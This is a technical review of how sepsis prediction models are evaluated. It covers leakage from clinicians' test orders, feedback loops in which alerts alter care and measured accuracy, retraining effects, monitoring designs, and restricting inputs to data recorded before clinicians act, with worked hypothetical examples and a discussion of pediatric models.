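Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of version 2, in which clinicians did not see the alerts, on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They had trained it on about 250,000 earlier encounters there. Clinicians in Wong's study did see the alerts. If an alert prompts a clinician to order a culture, the model can appear to have predicted sepsis before the clinician suspected it. Wong's team found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, and all four sites had already used alerts from version 1. This is some evidence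 against such an effect, but the alerts could still have prompted earlier orders for the same patients.

The teams also handled clinicians' recognition of sepsis differently. Wong's team moved the event time for sepsis patients, and Dutta's removed every score that came after a given type of order. The two methods have much the same effect for patients with sepsis, but they can differ for a patient without sepsis whose doctor orders a lactate test. She has no event time to move, so Wong's method leaves her scores unchanged, whereas Dutta's can lower her maximum score by removing the later ones.

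Under Sepsis-3, Dutta's team found no drop in AUROC when they removed scores generated after blood culture or antibiotic orders. When they removed scores generated after the first lactate order, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This drop is inconsistent with the statement in their discussion that they found "no significant degradation" before clinical recognition under any of the three sepsis definitions they tested.

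Dutta et al. set the time of sepsis at the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic, so their main analysis had already excluded nearly all scores from after those orders. This makes their 0.89 more meaningful than Kamran's 0.62. It also means that excluding the few remaining later scores was almost guaranteed not to cause a drop, so the absence of one provides no further evidence.

The lactate result is harder to interpret because the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 as the AUROC fell, and a model that loses useful information should normally do worse on both. One likely explanation is that this analysis kept mainly patients who had a lactate test at some point. Sepsis would be more common among them, which raises the AUPRC, and the patients without sepsis would be sicker and harder to distinguish from those with it, which lowers the AUROC. Wong's results support this explanation, because when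 Wong's team moved the event to the first lactate order but kept the other patients in the comparison, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.02 at any site.

If that explanation is right, the 0.75 measures how well version 2 separates patients whom clinicians were going to worry about anyway, and it isn't evidence that the model depends on lactate orders. Dutta's team could settle this by calculating the AUROC for the same patients with and without the later scores.

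Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that version 2 ranks patients better than chance before the first recorded order. They are weaker evidence about how much it helps with hospital inpatients, for whom the AUROC is lower.

### Sepsis labels that require treatment

Neither study can show whether version 2 finds sepsis that doctors would have missed. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if a clinician ordered a body fluid culture and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics, so their definition excludes untreated sepsis. The first dose had to come between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order. To count as having sepsis, the patient also needed a rise of at least two points on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, a score of organ function, within a set period around the time infection was suspected.

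Counting only treated patients as sepsis cases can reverse the ranking of two models. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with sepsis, doctors treat 90 and miss 10. Model A flags exactly the 90 treated patients. Model B flags 85 of them and all 10 missed patients. Model B detects more sepsis cases (95 versus 90), but model A ranks higher if only treated cases count (90 versus 85).

| | Model A | Model B |
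|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity according to the labels | 100% | 94% |
| False alarms according to the labels | 0 | 10 |
| Patients with sepsis flagged | 90 | 95 |
| Missed patients flagged | 0 | 10 |

Model B is more useful, but its best alerts count as false alarms under these labels. Moving the event time or removing later scores doesn't fix this, because the labels are wrong about which patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis left out cases that were never treated.

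The choice of definition also changes the results considerably. In Dutta's data, 5,832 encounters met Sepsis-3 (AUROC 0.89), 3,881 met a definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance (0.85), and 2,366 met one derived from a Medicare quality measure (0.94). The Medicare-based definition sets the time of sepsis by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction, so clinicians may order cultures and antibiotics before that time. Removing the scores that followed those orders lowered the AUROC slightly under this definition and did not lower it under the other two.

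Even that definition depends on clinicians, because some kinds of organ failure appear in the record only if somebody orders a blood test.

### An independent reference for early recognition

Yang and colleagues propose a way to test models without using later treatment to decide who was ill. They separate two claims that developers often treat as one. The first is that a model predicts a future event, such as recorded sepsis, before clinicians act. To support this claim, researchers first choose proxies for when clinicians recognized the illness, then test the model on scores that precede those proxies and repeat the analysis with other reasonable proxies. The second claim, that the model detects a change already under way in the patient before clinicians do, needs more evidence.

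The choice of proxy affects both claims, because a late one makes any model look early.

| Recognition proxy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written suspicion | "Suspected bile leak" in a ward note | Staff may write it late or not at all |
| Investigation | Blood culture, lactate test, scan | The order may follow a routine protocol |
| Treatment | Antibiotics, transfer to intensive care | Treatment usually follows earlier concern |
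| Formal documentation | Diagnosis code, complication grade | Staff may enter it days later |

A good forecast of sepsis doesn't establish that a model recognizes a current change. Let p be the probability that a patient's condition has already changed, and s the probability that the record will later show sepsis. Let α be the chance of recorded sepsis for patients who have changed, and β the chance for those who have not. If the later event depends on the model's inputs only through the patient's current state, then

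s = β + (α − β) × p

Suppose a model correctly gives one group of patients a 30% risk of sepsis and another group a 70% risk. If α is 1 and β is 0, then the condition of 30% of the first group and 70% of the second has already changed. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the shares are 17% and 83%. Both versions fit the recorded sepsis cases perfectly, so researchers need a separate judgment of the patient's state at the time to determine which one is true.

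Yang and colleagues suggest assessing patients with validated rules or with reviewers who see only what was on file at a given moment. In their example, reviewers judge whether patients on the third day after major pancreatic surgery have departed from the expected recovery, using the observations, drain output and laboratory results available by 6:00 that morning. A departure counts even if it later resolves by itself. The reviewers don't know who later had a complication, and the sample includes patients who recovered without one.

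The evaluation then consists of three tests:

1. Check the reference. Researchers set the criteria in advance, hide later events and the model's output from the reviewers, and report how often the reviewers agree.
2. Check the model against the reference. They measure its ranking, its calibration and the number of false alerts per patient-hour or patient-day.
3. Check the timing. They compare the model's first alert with the recognition proxy and with the period in which the change became recognizable.

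Suppose reviewers examine a patient's record as it stood at 2:00, 6:00, 10:00 and 14:00, and first see a clear change at 10:00. The change therefore became recognizable after 6:00 and no later than 10:00. A doctor orders a blood culture, the proxy for suspicion, at 15:00. An alert at 5:00 is a prediction, because the record did not yet show a clear change. An alert at 8:00 could be either prediction or recognition, because the change may have become recognizable before or after it. An alert at 12:00 is recognition, three hours before the culture order. An alert at 16:00 comes after the doctor has acted.

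Yang and colleagues insist on the independent reference because the alternative is circular. If researchers define the target as a change that clinicians have not yet recognized, any correct alert by definition comes before recognition.

The paper proposes the framework but does not apply it to patient data. Reviewing records at several time points would take much more work than extracting orders from a database, although Yang and colleagues would limit manual review to a sample. Reviewers also see less than a doctor at the bedside, and they may infer her suspicion from an unscheduled blood result. The proxy marks only what the doctor recorded, and she may have been worried for an hour before ordering anything. The tests, like any based on records alone, can therefore show only that a model was earlier than the first recorded sign of recognition.

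### Tests that nobody has ordered yet

A model that needs blood results can fail when nobody suspects sepsis. A doctor who isn't worried orders no tests, so the model can't raise an alert that would prompt the doctor to suspect it. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) call this problem an "awareness deadlock" in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*. They built an emergency department model that avoids using tests ordered after the first evaluation. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, the model uses only data available at triage, the quick assessment on arrival.

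*The impact of laboratory data missingness on sepsis diagnosis timeliness* (Lam, Boussina and colleagues, 2024) measured how often laboratory results were missing for 5,985 sepsis patients at two hospitals in San Diego. The study took the first blood culture or antibiotic as the time of suspicion and counted how many of five laboratory measures of organ failure, including creatinine and lactate, were missing from the six hours before it. The table separates patients whose records showed organ failure only after the suspicion from those whose records showed it earlier.

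| Unit | Share with organ failure recorded after suspicion | Tests missing, failure recorded after | Tests missing, failure recorded before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 48.7% | 4.23 of 5 | 2.83 of 5 |
| Wards | 30.8% | 4.04 of 5 | 3.38 of 5 |
| Intensive care | 14.4% | 3.98 of 5 | 3.19 of 5 |

On average, more than half of the laboratory tests were missing in every group, even in intensive care, while vital signs were complete. A model that relies heavily on these test results would often have had little data in the hours when it could have warned of sepsis before the doctor suspected it.

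Part of the difference between the two groups comes from the definitions, because a record can't show an abnormal creatinine level until somebody measures creatinine. The study also doesn't show that earlier tests would have been abnormal or that earlier treatment would have followed. Lam and colleagues want to develop a system that orders laboratory tests for high-risk patients before a clinician suspects sepsis, but it would need a trial to establish any benefit. Five of the six authors are founders or employees of a company that sells clinical decision tools.

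## What happens to the signal when the model changes care

A lactate order helps predict sepsis because a doctor who orders the test is usually worried about the patient. Once a sepsis model sends alerts, she may order the test because of an alert, or not order it because there was no alert. Whether she ordered the test is then a less reliable sign of her own concern. Alerts can also change which patients become seriously ill, so deployment can distort measured performance even for a model that uses no orders as inputs.

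In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. Before the hospital installs a model, doctors order a lactate test for 80 of the septic patients and 90 of the other 900. Patients with an order therefore have a 47% chance of sepsis (80/170), and patients without one have a 2.4% chance (20/830). Used as the only predictor, the presence of an order has an AUROC of 0.85.

### Clinicians wait for the alert

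Suppose doctors come to trust the alerts and stop ordering lactate on a mild suspicion. They now place early orders for half as many patients, 40 with sepsis and 45 without. An order still means a 47% chance of sepsis (40/85), so checking the PPV of orders would not detect the change. But 60 septic patients now have no order, compared with 20 before. A model trained on the old records would assign patients without an order a risk of 2.4%, when their real risk is now 6.6% (60/915). The AUROC of the order falls to about 0.68.

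The doctor is waiting for an alert, but the model has not received the order that would have triggered it. In Prasad's similar "awareness deadlock," the doctor suspects nothing, whereas here she has a suspicion and leaves it to the model. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model that uses clinicians' actions as inputs depends on clinicians continuing to act up to the moment of prediction, but they did not measure how often clinicians stop. A model that used only vital signs would still receive its inputs as long as nurses kept measuring them on schedule.

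### The alert causes the order

Doctors may instead order more tests. Suppose they still order lactate for the original 170 patients, and alerts lead them to test 200 more, 10 of whom have sepsis.

| | Septic patients with an order | Other patients with an order | Chance of sepsis, given an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alerts | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 80/170 = 47% |
| With alerts | 90 of 100 | 280 of 900 | 90/370 = 24% |

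The patients' physiology is the same in both rows. A model that still used the old risks of 47% and 2.4% would predict about 189 cases of sepsis when there were 100. The AUROC of the order falls to 0.79.

The extra orders can also mislead a doctor about a single patient. Suppose the model sends an alert at 10:00, the doctor orders lactate at 10:10, and the order raises the next score, at 10:15. She may think the patient is getting worse, although the score rose only because she responded to the alert.

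Recording which orders followed an alert would help, because developers could then treat the two kinds of order as different inputs. The chance of sepsis would still be 47% among the original 170 patients, but only 5% among the 200 whom doctors tested because of an alert. Sorting the orders correctly would be difficult, though, since a doctor who was already worried might happen to place her order just after an alert.

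Alerts can also affect the outcome labels. If the definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can cause a doubtful case to be recorded as sepsis. The alert then counts as correct partly because the doctor acted on it, which can raise the measured AUROC.

### Treatment prevents the outcome

Now suppose the hospital uses a model to predict septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. Without alerts, 100 of the 1,000 patients would go into shock. The model flags 80 of them and 120 others. Staff treat all 200 flagged patients, and the treatment prevents 40 of the 80 cases.

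| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 87% | 83% |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| All patients who go into shock | 100 | 60 |

The model is the same in both columns, but 40 patients have avoided shock, so the warnings about them count as false alarms in the hospital's data.

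Researchers call such a model a victim of its own success, a phrase from the title of a 2019 paper by Lenert, Matheny and Walsh. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models linked to the most effective treatments may therefore look the least accurate. Doctors might then stop trusting a model that was helping their patients.

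In a 2026 preprint, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon used a published model based on health records to simulate what happens when a model's alerts lead to treatment. Each untreated patient the model flagged had a set probability of receiving a simulated treatment, and the treatment had a set probability of preventing the bad outcome. The measured AUROC fell considerably as both probabilities approached 1, although the model's real ability to predict had not changed. In further simulations, increasing the probability of treatment by 0.16 distorted the measured sensitivity by about 40% and the PPV by about 65%, relative to their true values.

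Ansari and colleagues also derive a correction:

PPV without alerts = observed PPV − (change in the outcome rate due to the model / share of patients flagged)

In the shock example, alerts lower the rate of shock from 10% to 6%, a change of −0.04, and the model flags 20% of patients. Adding 0.04/0.20 to the observed PPV of 0.20 gives a corrected PPV of 0.40, which is the true value. The correction worked well in the simulations, but a real hospital doesn't know how much alerts change the rate. To estimate this, it would have to estimate what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and models that make one prediction per patient or stay.

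Including the treatment as a model input can make the distortion worse. In past records, patients who received antibiotics were often sicker, so a model may raise its risk estimate when antibiotics are ordered, even if they lower the patient's actual risk.

### Performative prediction and retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo's team instead write D(θ) for the distribution that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. The expected loss of the model in use, its performative risk, is

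PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is one patient's inputs and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data, so the usual theory of training doesn't apply. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this effect can make a prediction wrong or make it come true.

Hospitals usually respond to changed data by retraining the model, so each new model is fitted to data that the previous one helped produce. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helps produce would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function meets certain conditions and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Without those conditions, retraining may keep changing the model indefinitely. Even when a model is stable,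 another may be more accurate in use, and neither stability nor accuracy measures whether patients do better.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) applies similar reasoning to risk scores in health care. In one of its examples, a score correctly identifies a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take patients off it. A new score trained on who was taking the drug at the start and who was later admitted will underestimate the drug's danger. If the hospital replaces the old score with the new one, doctors may leave patients on the drug.

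A made-up calculation shows what repeated retraining can do. Take a group of patients with a 40% risk of shock without treatment, and suppose doctors treat them more intensively when the score is higher:

observed risk = 40% − 0.5 × predicted risk

The first model learns from records made before alerts existed and predicts 40%. With that model in use, the observed risk is 20%, so the second model predicts 20%. Doctors then treat less, and the observed risk rises to 30%. Further rounds give 25% and 27.5%, and the predictions settle at about 26.7%. That figure is correct for patients who receive the treatment it prompts, but the risk without treatment is still 40%.

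The predictions never settle if doctors respond more sharply. Suppose they treat only patients with a score above 30%, and treatment lowers one group's risk of shock from 40% to 10%. The first model predicts 40%, so doctors treat the whole group and 10% go into shock. The second, trained on those outcomes, predicts 10%, so they treat nobody and 40% go into shock. The third predicts 40% again.

Liley and colleagues prove that both patterns can occur, depending on how strongly care responds to the score. Their proofs concern an idealized system in which each new model is fitted perfectly to the latest data alone and completely replaces the previous one. They also construct a case in which a better training method gives worse measured performance after deployment, which could lead a hospital to reject a good update.

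Retraining can also reinforce mistakes. If a model wrongly flags 20 patients and doctors diagnose sepsis in five of them because of the alert, the next model will learn from those five as true cases and may flag more patients like them. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning in health care, warns that such loops can amplify errors and increase false positives. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) cites two conference papers by Adam, Chang and colleagues, one on these feedback loops (2020) and one on error amplification in updated models (2022).

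### Harmful models with a good AUROC

A model can also harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy in patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and offers radiotherapy only to patients with a good outlook, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

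To illustrate the effect on AUROC with invented numbers, suppose the hospital has 100 patients with each type of tumor and used to treat all of them.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumors | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumors | 50% | 30% |
| Survivors among the 200 patients | 120 | 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

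Under the new policy, 20 more patients die by six months. The policy also widens the survival gap between the two groups. This makes survivors easier to distinguish from patients who die, so the AUROC rises.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind cannot lower the AUROC if treatment never makes any group worse off. The result doesn't depend on how accurate the model was on past patients, so a good score at other hospitals offers no protection. The proof covers a simple setting, in which the model divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. The paper contains no patient data. Its numerical experiments, though, found harmful policies under ordinary treatment effects, some of which raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. Withholding treatment because of a poor predicted outcome is also real practice. Doctors use prognostic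 scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients who are unlikely to live long.

In the same simple setting, one can tell whether a change in AUROC is a good or bad sign by knowing how the hospital treated patients before the model was introduced.

| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
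| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Retraining can make the harm harder to see. Balcarcel's team describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients when a model predicts less than a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors stop offering them ECMO, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. Its predictions would also not reflect any improvement in ECMO that might have saved these patients, because none of them would receive it.

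### Why monitoring AUROC is not enough

Hospitals often monitor a model by recalculating its AUROC every few months. In the invented examples, a hospital would learn little from the result about what is happening to patients.

| What happened | Change in AUROC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors waited for alerts before ordering lactate | 0.85 to 0.68 | Probably worse, because tests came later |
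| Alerts prompted more lactate orders | 0.85 to 0.79 | 10 more septic patients tested, and 190 others |
| Treatment after alerts prevented shock | 0.83 to 0.75 | 40 fewer cases of shock |
| Doctors withheld radiotherapy | 0.60 to 0.70 | 20 fewer survivors |

A change in patient mix or a new laboratory system could produce similar figures. A hospital that stopped using any model whose AUROC fell by 0.08 would drop the one that prevented shock and keep the one that harmed cancer patients.

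Calibration is more informative. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 30% survive. Van Amsterdam's team prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, then either treatment did not change or the change made no difference. Good calibration after deployment therefore isn't necessarily reassuring, because using a helpful model should make some of its predictions wrong. Poor calibration doesn't identify the cause. If shock is rarer than predicted, the alerts may have worked, or this winter's patients may have been less ill.

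The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome, is 97.5% in both columns of the shock example because the alerts did not affect unflagged patients. Ansari's team show that this value stays the same whenever a model changes care only through its alerts, so a fall would suggest a problem other than successful treatment. But that condition fails if doctors take the absence of an alert as reassurance, for example by waiting for one before ordering tests.

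Hospitals can also track orders, treatments and patient outcomes directly. Balcarcel's team recommends measuring how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If they usually follow it and the predicted event becomes rarer, a falling AUROC may be a sign of success. But comparing outcomes before and after deployment is weak evidence by itself, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

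According to van Amsterdam's team, guidance from US and European drug and device regulators recommends monitoring after deployment but focuses on predictive performance. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require developers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect the model's later performance.

### Evidence from live use

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described feedback loops that amplify bias as "not yet observed in healthcare", though researchers had noted them in predictive policing. The later work by Liley, van Amsterdam, Ansari, Balcarcel and their colleagues consists of proofs, simulations and hypothetical cases, which show that these effects can happen and how large they could be under stated assumptions, but not how often they happen in hospitals.

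The 2026 evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems comes closer to an observed case, because version 2 was sending live alerts. Wong and colleagues say the alerts may have changed when and how often clinicians ordered antibiotics and cultures, which could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They did not measure this effect. The steady rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2 is only weak evidence against such an effect, because opposite changes can cancel out. For example, alerts might have led doctors to record more mild cases while earlier treatment prevented some severe ones.

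The comparison between the two versions has a related weakness because version 2 sent the alerts while version 1 ran silently. Any labels that the alerts created would favor version 2, and any organ failure that treatment prevented would count against version 2. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but Wong's team says this was not feasible because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

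### Silent running, held-out patients and staggered rollout

A hospital can learn more by controlling who sees the alerts. Before launch, it can run the model silently. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of sepsis prediction after major abdominal surgery, says this can test, among other things, whether the data arrive in time, how many alerts staff would receive and how well the model predicts on current patients. A silent period also gives a baseline for how often doctors order lactate, and for which patients, without the model's influence. It cannot show how doctors will respond to the alerts. If an older model is already sending alerts, the baseline includes that model's effects.

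After launch, the hospital can withhold alerts for a random sample of patients while still calculating their scores. If it did this for 200 of the 1,000 patients in the shock example, about 20 of them would go into shock, and the PPV of the hidden flags would be about 40%. Among the 800 patients whose alerts stayed on, about 48 would go into shock, and the PPV would be 20%. The difference between the two groups shows that treatment is preventing shock and that the model still predicts as well as before. Liley's team list a held-out group among the ways to update a score safely, because the score has not affected those patients' care. With only 20 cases, the estimates would be imprecise.

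The held-out patients still have doctors who are used to the alerts. A doctor who has learned to wait for an alert may wait for one that never comes, and the patient would then get worse care than before the hospital had the model. The comparison would make the alerts look more useful than they are. There is also an ethical objection. Ansari's team argue that once the alerts are part of standard care, withholding them may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the attention they receive.

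In a staggered rollout, the hospital introduces the alerts on different wards at different times, preferably in random order. It can then compare wards with and without alerts in the same month, which reduces the influence of seasons and other changes. Because all the doctors on a ward switch together, the comparison can also capture the effects of waiting for alerts, provided that few doctors work on both kinds of ward. To tell which mechanism is responsible, the hospital needs to compare AUROC, early lactate orders, orders that follow alerts, and patient outcomes. The comparison ends when the last ward switches, whereas a held-out group can continue for as long as the model is in use.

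Van Amsterdam's and Balcarcel's teams both favor a related design, the cluster-randomized trial, in which some wards, hospitals or clinicians get the model and others do not. This design directly tests whether patients do better with the model. Such trials are expensive and can take years, and by the time they report results, the hospital may have changed its care or replaced the model.

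## Limiting inputs to what exists before clinicians act

When alerts change how doctors order tests, a model that relies on those orders loses part of its input. Developers can avoid this by using only pre-intervention features, which are inputs whose existence and value do not depend on a clinician having acted on suspicion. Examples include a patient's age and a pulse that nurses take from everyone on the ward at 6:00. A lactate level measured because a doctor feared sepsis would be excluded.

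To apply the definition, developers need to know where each entry came from and why someone made it. They can learn little about this from the name of a database column, because one column can hold both routine and urgent tests.

### Choosing the inputs

1. State the decision that the model should support. "Predict sepsis" is too vague, but "prompt a ward doctor to examine patients whom nobody suspects of sepsis" gives a basis for accepting or rejecting each input.
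2. Fix a prediction time that doesn't depend on suspicion, such as 6:00 each day. Albu and colleagues note that new laboratory results can also trigger a prediction. A clinician's order would then determine when the model runs, even if the model ignored the result.
3. Record when each value became visible. Yang and colleagues separate the time when staff collected a sample, the time when the laboratory produced the result and the time when clinicians could see it. If the laboratory later corrected the value, a test on old records should use the original figure.
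4. Trace why each entry exists: a routine, a protocol or a suspicion.
5. Remove whatever depends on suspicion of the target illness, including gaps and timestamps that would reveal it.

In the last step, developers can keep some inputs that result from a clinician's choices. For example, a doctor may measure creatinine to set the dose of a painkiller, and a sepsis model could keep that result. But few databases record the reason for a test, so developers have to infer it from ward schedules and standard order sets, or ask the staff.

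This example applies the procedure to an invented patient on a surgical ward. The model runs at 6:00, and nurses check everyone's vital signs at 21:45 and 5:45.

| Entry | Why it exists | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Age 71, bowel operation three days ago | Staff record this for everyone | Yes |
| Antibiotic dose just before the operation | Protocol for all such operations | Yes |
| White cell count from yesterday morning | Routine blood draw | Yes |
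| Pulse of 88 at 21:45 | Scheduled check | Yes |
| Pulse of 104 at 0:30 | A nurse thought he looked unwell | No |
| Lactate order at 1:10 | The doctor suspected sepsis | No |
| Normal lactate result at 1:50 | The same order | No |
| Move to a bed near the nurses at 2:30 | Staff wanted to watch him | No |
| Pulse of 108 at 5:45 | Scheduled check | Yes |
| White cell count drawn at 5:00, visible at 6:20 | Routine blood draw | Only for later predictions |
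| Sepsis code entered after discharge | Billing | No |

The restriction excludes the pulse of 104 because of how it came to be measured, even though it was a real measurement of the patient's body. The restriction also doesn't remove every effect of clinicians' actions. If the doctor gave him fluids at 2:00, his pulse at 5:45 partly reflects her treatment. And an alert at 6:00 would still come almost five hours after she ordered the lactate test, so developers who restrict the inputs must also test the model on predictions made before anyone acted.

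### Why deleting orders and drugs is not enough

A quicker approach is to delete every order and drug field. For this patient, that would remove the lactate order and the harmless antibiotic dose given before the operation, but keep the lactate result, the extra pulse reading and the bed move.

The result matters because its existence reveals the order. In the emergency department data that Prasad and colleagues used for training, 51% of the patients without sepsis had no lactate result, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. A model that knew only whether a result existed would have an AUROC of

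(0.99 × 0.51) + ½ × (0.99 × 0.49 + 0.01 × 0.51) = 0.75

That is close to the 0.78 that Prasad's team got in the same patients using age, sex and vital signs at triage. Lactate had an advantage in this comparison because some of the tests for it came hours after triage.

This signal can also change in strength during a hospital stay. In *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning*, staff were more likely to have ordered a C-reactive protein test, which measures inflammation, for patients who developed an infection. The odds ratio rose to 6.06 by the seventh day after surgery.

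Several common inputs still reveal a test order after it is deleted. These include the time since the last test, the number of tests, and a missing-value flag, which records whether a result exists. Filling in missing values doesn't necessarily hide that they were missing. Prasad's team cite a sepsis model whose developers replaced missing values with −9,999 because doing so improved performance. An untested patient therefore had an impossibly low lactate level, which the model could learn to treat as a sign of health.

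Plausible replacement values can have a similar effect. *Preserving Informative Presence* tested an early warning model that fills gaps with normal values by default, and the model did worse when the researchers used averages or statistical estimates instead. Normal values probably work well on past data because untested patients are usually healthier, but they would give false reassurance about a patient whose illness everyone has missed. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate network to estimate missing results and acknowledged that the prediction model could still partly recover which tests staff had done.

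Some developers keep these signals deliberately. *SepsisLens* (2026), a sepsis model for intensive care, uses when staff took each measurement and whether they took it at all. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), missing-value flags generally gave better predictions of bloodstream infection than other ways of handling gaps. But the paper warns that a flag is useful only while staff habits stay the same. If managers start requiring nurses to tick a box for each routine check, a missing tick no longer means what it did in the training data.

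A flag can also have opposite meanings. *Comparing conventional and Bayesian workflows for clinical outcome prediction modelling*, a study of severe COVID-19, used "test not taken" as an input. It notes that doctors may skip a test because the patient is doing well, or because the patient is dying and the result would change nothing.

### Four ways to restrict the data

| Option | What the model loses | What can still reveal suspicion |
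|---|---|---|
| Use only routine data | Urgent test results, which may be the most abnormal | Urgent entries that developers mistake for routine ones |
| Use results without their timing | Trends, and the difference between a fresh result and an old one | The existence of each result |
| Measure everyone on a fixed schedule | Changes between measurements | Effects of earlier treatment on the values |
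| Monitor everyone continuously | Blood results and what staff notice at the bedside | The choice of whom to monitor, if not everyone |

Prasad's team tried the routine option with a model that used nine inputs available for nearly every patient at triage. It reached an AUROC of 0.77 on held-out patients. A second model, which added three yes-or-no questions about the patient and whether the patient had a major chronic illness, reached 0.83. The questions use human observation without depending on suspicion, because staff would answer them for everyone. In the study, however, reviewers answered them later from the triage note and the first account of the illness, so it's uncertain how well busy nurses would answer them.

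Including test results without their times is the weakest option. The inputs don't distinguish a lactate level of 2 measured ten minutes ago from one measured yesterday, and they may still reveal which patients had the test.

A fixed schedule solves that problem only if a hospital tests everyone, which requires extra blood draws, work and expense. Developers can imitate a schedule in old records by keeping only patients who had every test, but then clinicians' decisions determine who is in the study. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index*, a study of intensive care patients with sepsis, included one analysis that required ten common blood tests, which left 375 patients, 90 of whom died. In the main analysis at the same hospital, 379 of 394 exclusions were for tests that staff had not done.

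Continuous monitoring comes closest to recording a patient's condition without depending on a clinician's concern, but on an ordinary ward, clinicians often connect a patient to a monitor because they are already concerned. Complete recordings are also rare. *Machine Learning Models for the Early Real-Time Prediction of Deterioration* screened 7,156 intensive care patients and found only 173 with the required 24 hours of vital signs and clean documentation. Its best model had an AUROC of 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.91.

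### The PECARN sepsis models

Some of the largest models of this kind come from the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) in the United States. In *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, Alpern, Scott and colleagues (2025) used data from the first four hours of an emergency visit to predict whether a child would have sepsis within 48 hours of arrival. They trained the models on 1,604,422 visits from 2016 to early 2020 and tested them on 719,298 visits from 2021 and 2022, all at five health systems.

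The team tried to avoid markers of clinical judgment, according to Don't Forget the Bubbles' *Using machine learning to predict sepsis in kids*, a review by two pediatric doctors. It lists these inputs, with no laboratory results, test orders or drugs among them:

| Group | Inputs | Possible link to clinicians' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Emergency Severity Index, means of arrival, advance notice or referral | A nurse or another doctor has already assessed the child |
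| Observations | Weight, vital signs adjusted for age, oxygen saturation, pain score | Staff may skip a measurement if the child looks well |
| Medical complexity | Emergency visits in the past year, chronic conditions, a central line or breathing tube in the neck | Mostly earlier care, before the present illness |
| Biology | Age, sex | None |

The Emergency Severity Index is a triage score from 1 to 5 based on a clinician's judgment. For less urgent patients, the nurse assigns it partly by estimating how many resources, such as blood tests and scans, the patient will need. A model that uses the score can therefore include a forecast of test orders even if it excludes the orders themselves.

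Don't Forget the Bubbles reports that removing the index made little difference to performance. This is reassuring, but the other inputs may contain some of the same judgment. For example, oxygen saturation was an important input, and a missing reading may mean that the nurse saw no trouble with the child's breathing.

A model that combined many decision trees had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for a logistic regression. PECARN reports that the tree model's specificity was 80.7% at the cutoff that caught 90% of sepsis cases. Only 0.37% of the test visits involved sepsis, so 100,000 visits would include 370 cases. The tree model would flag 333 of them, along with about 19,200 children without sepsis, so about one in 59 flagged children would have sepsis.

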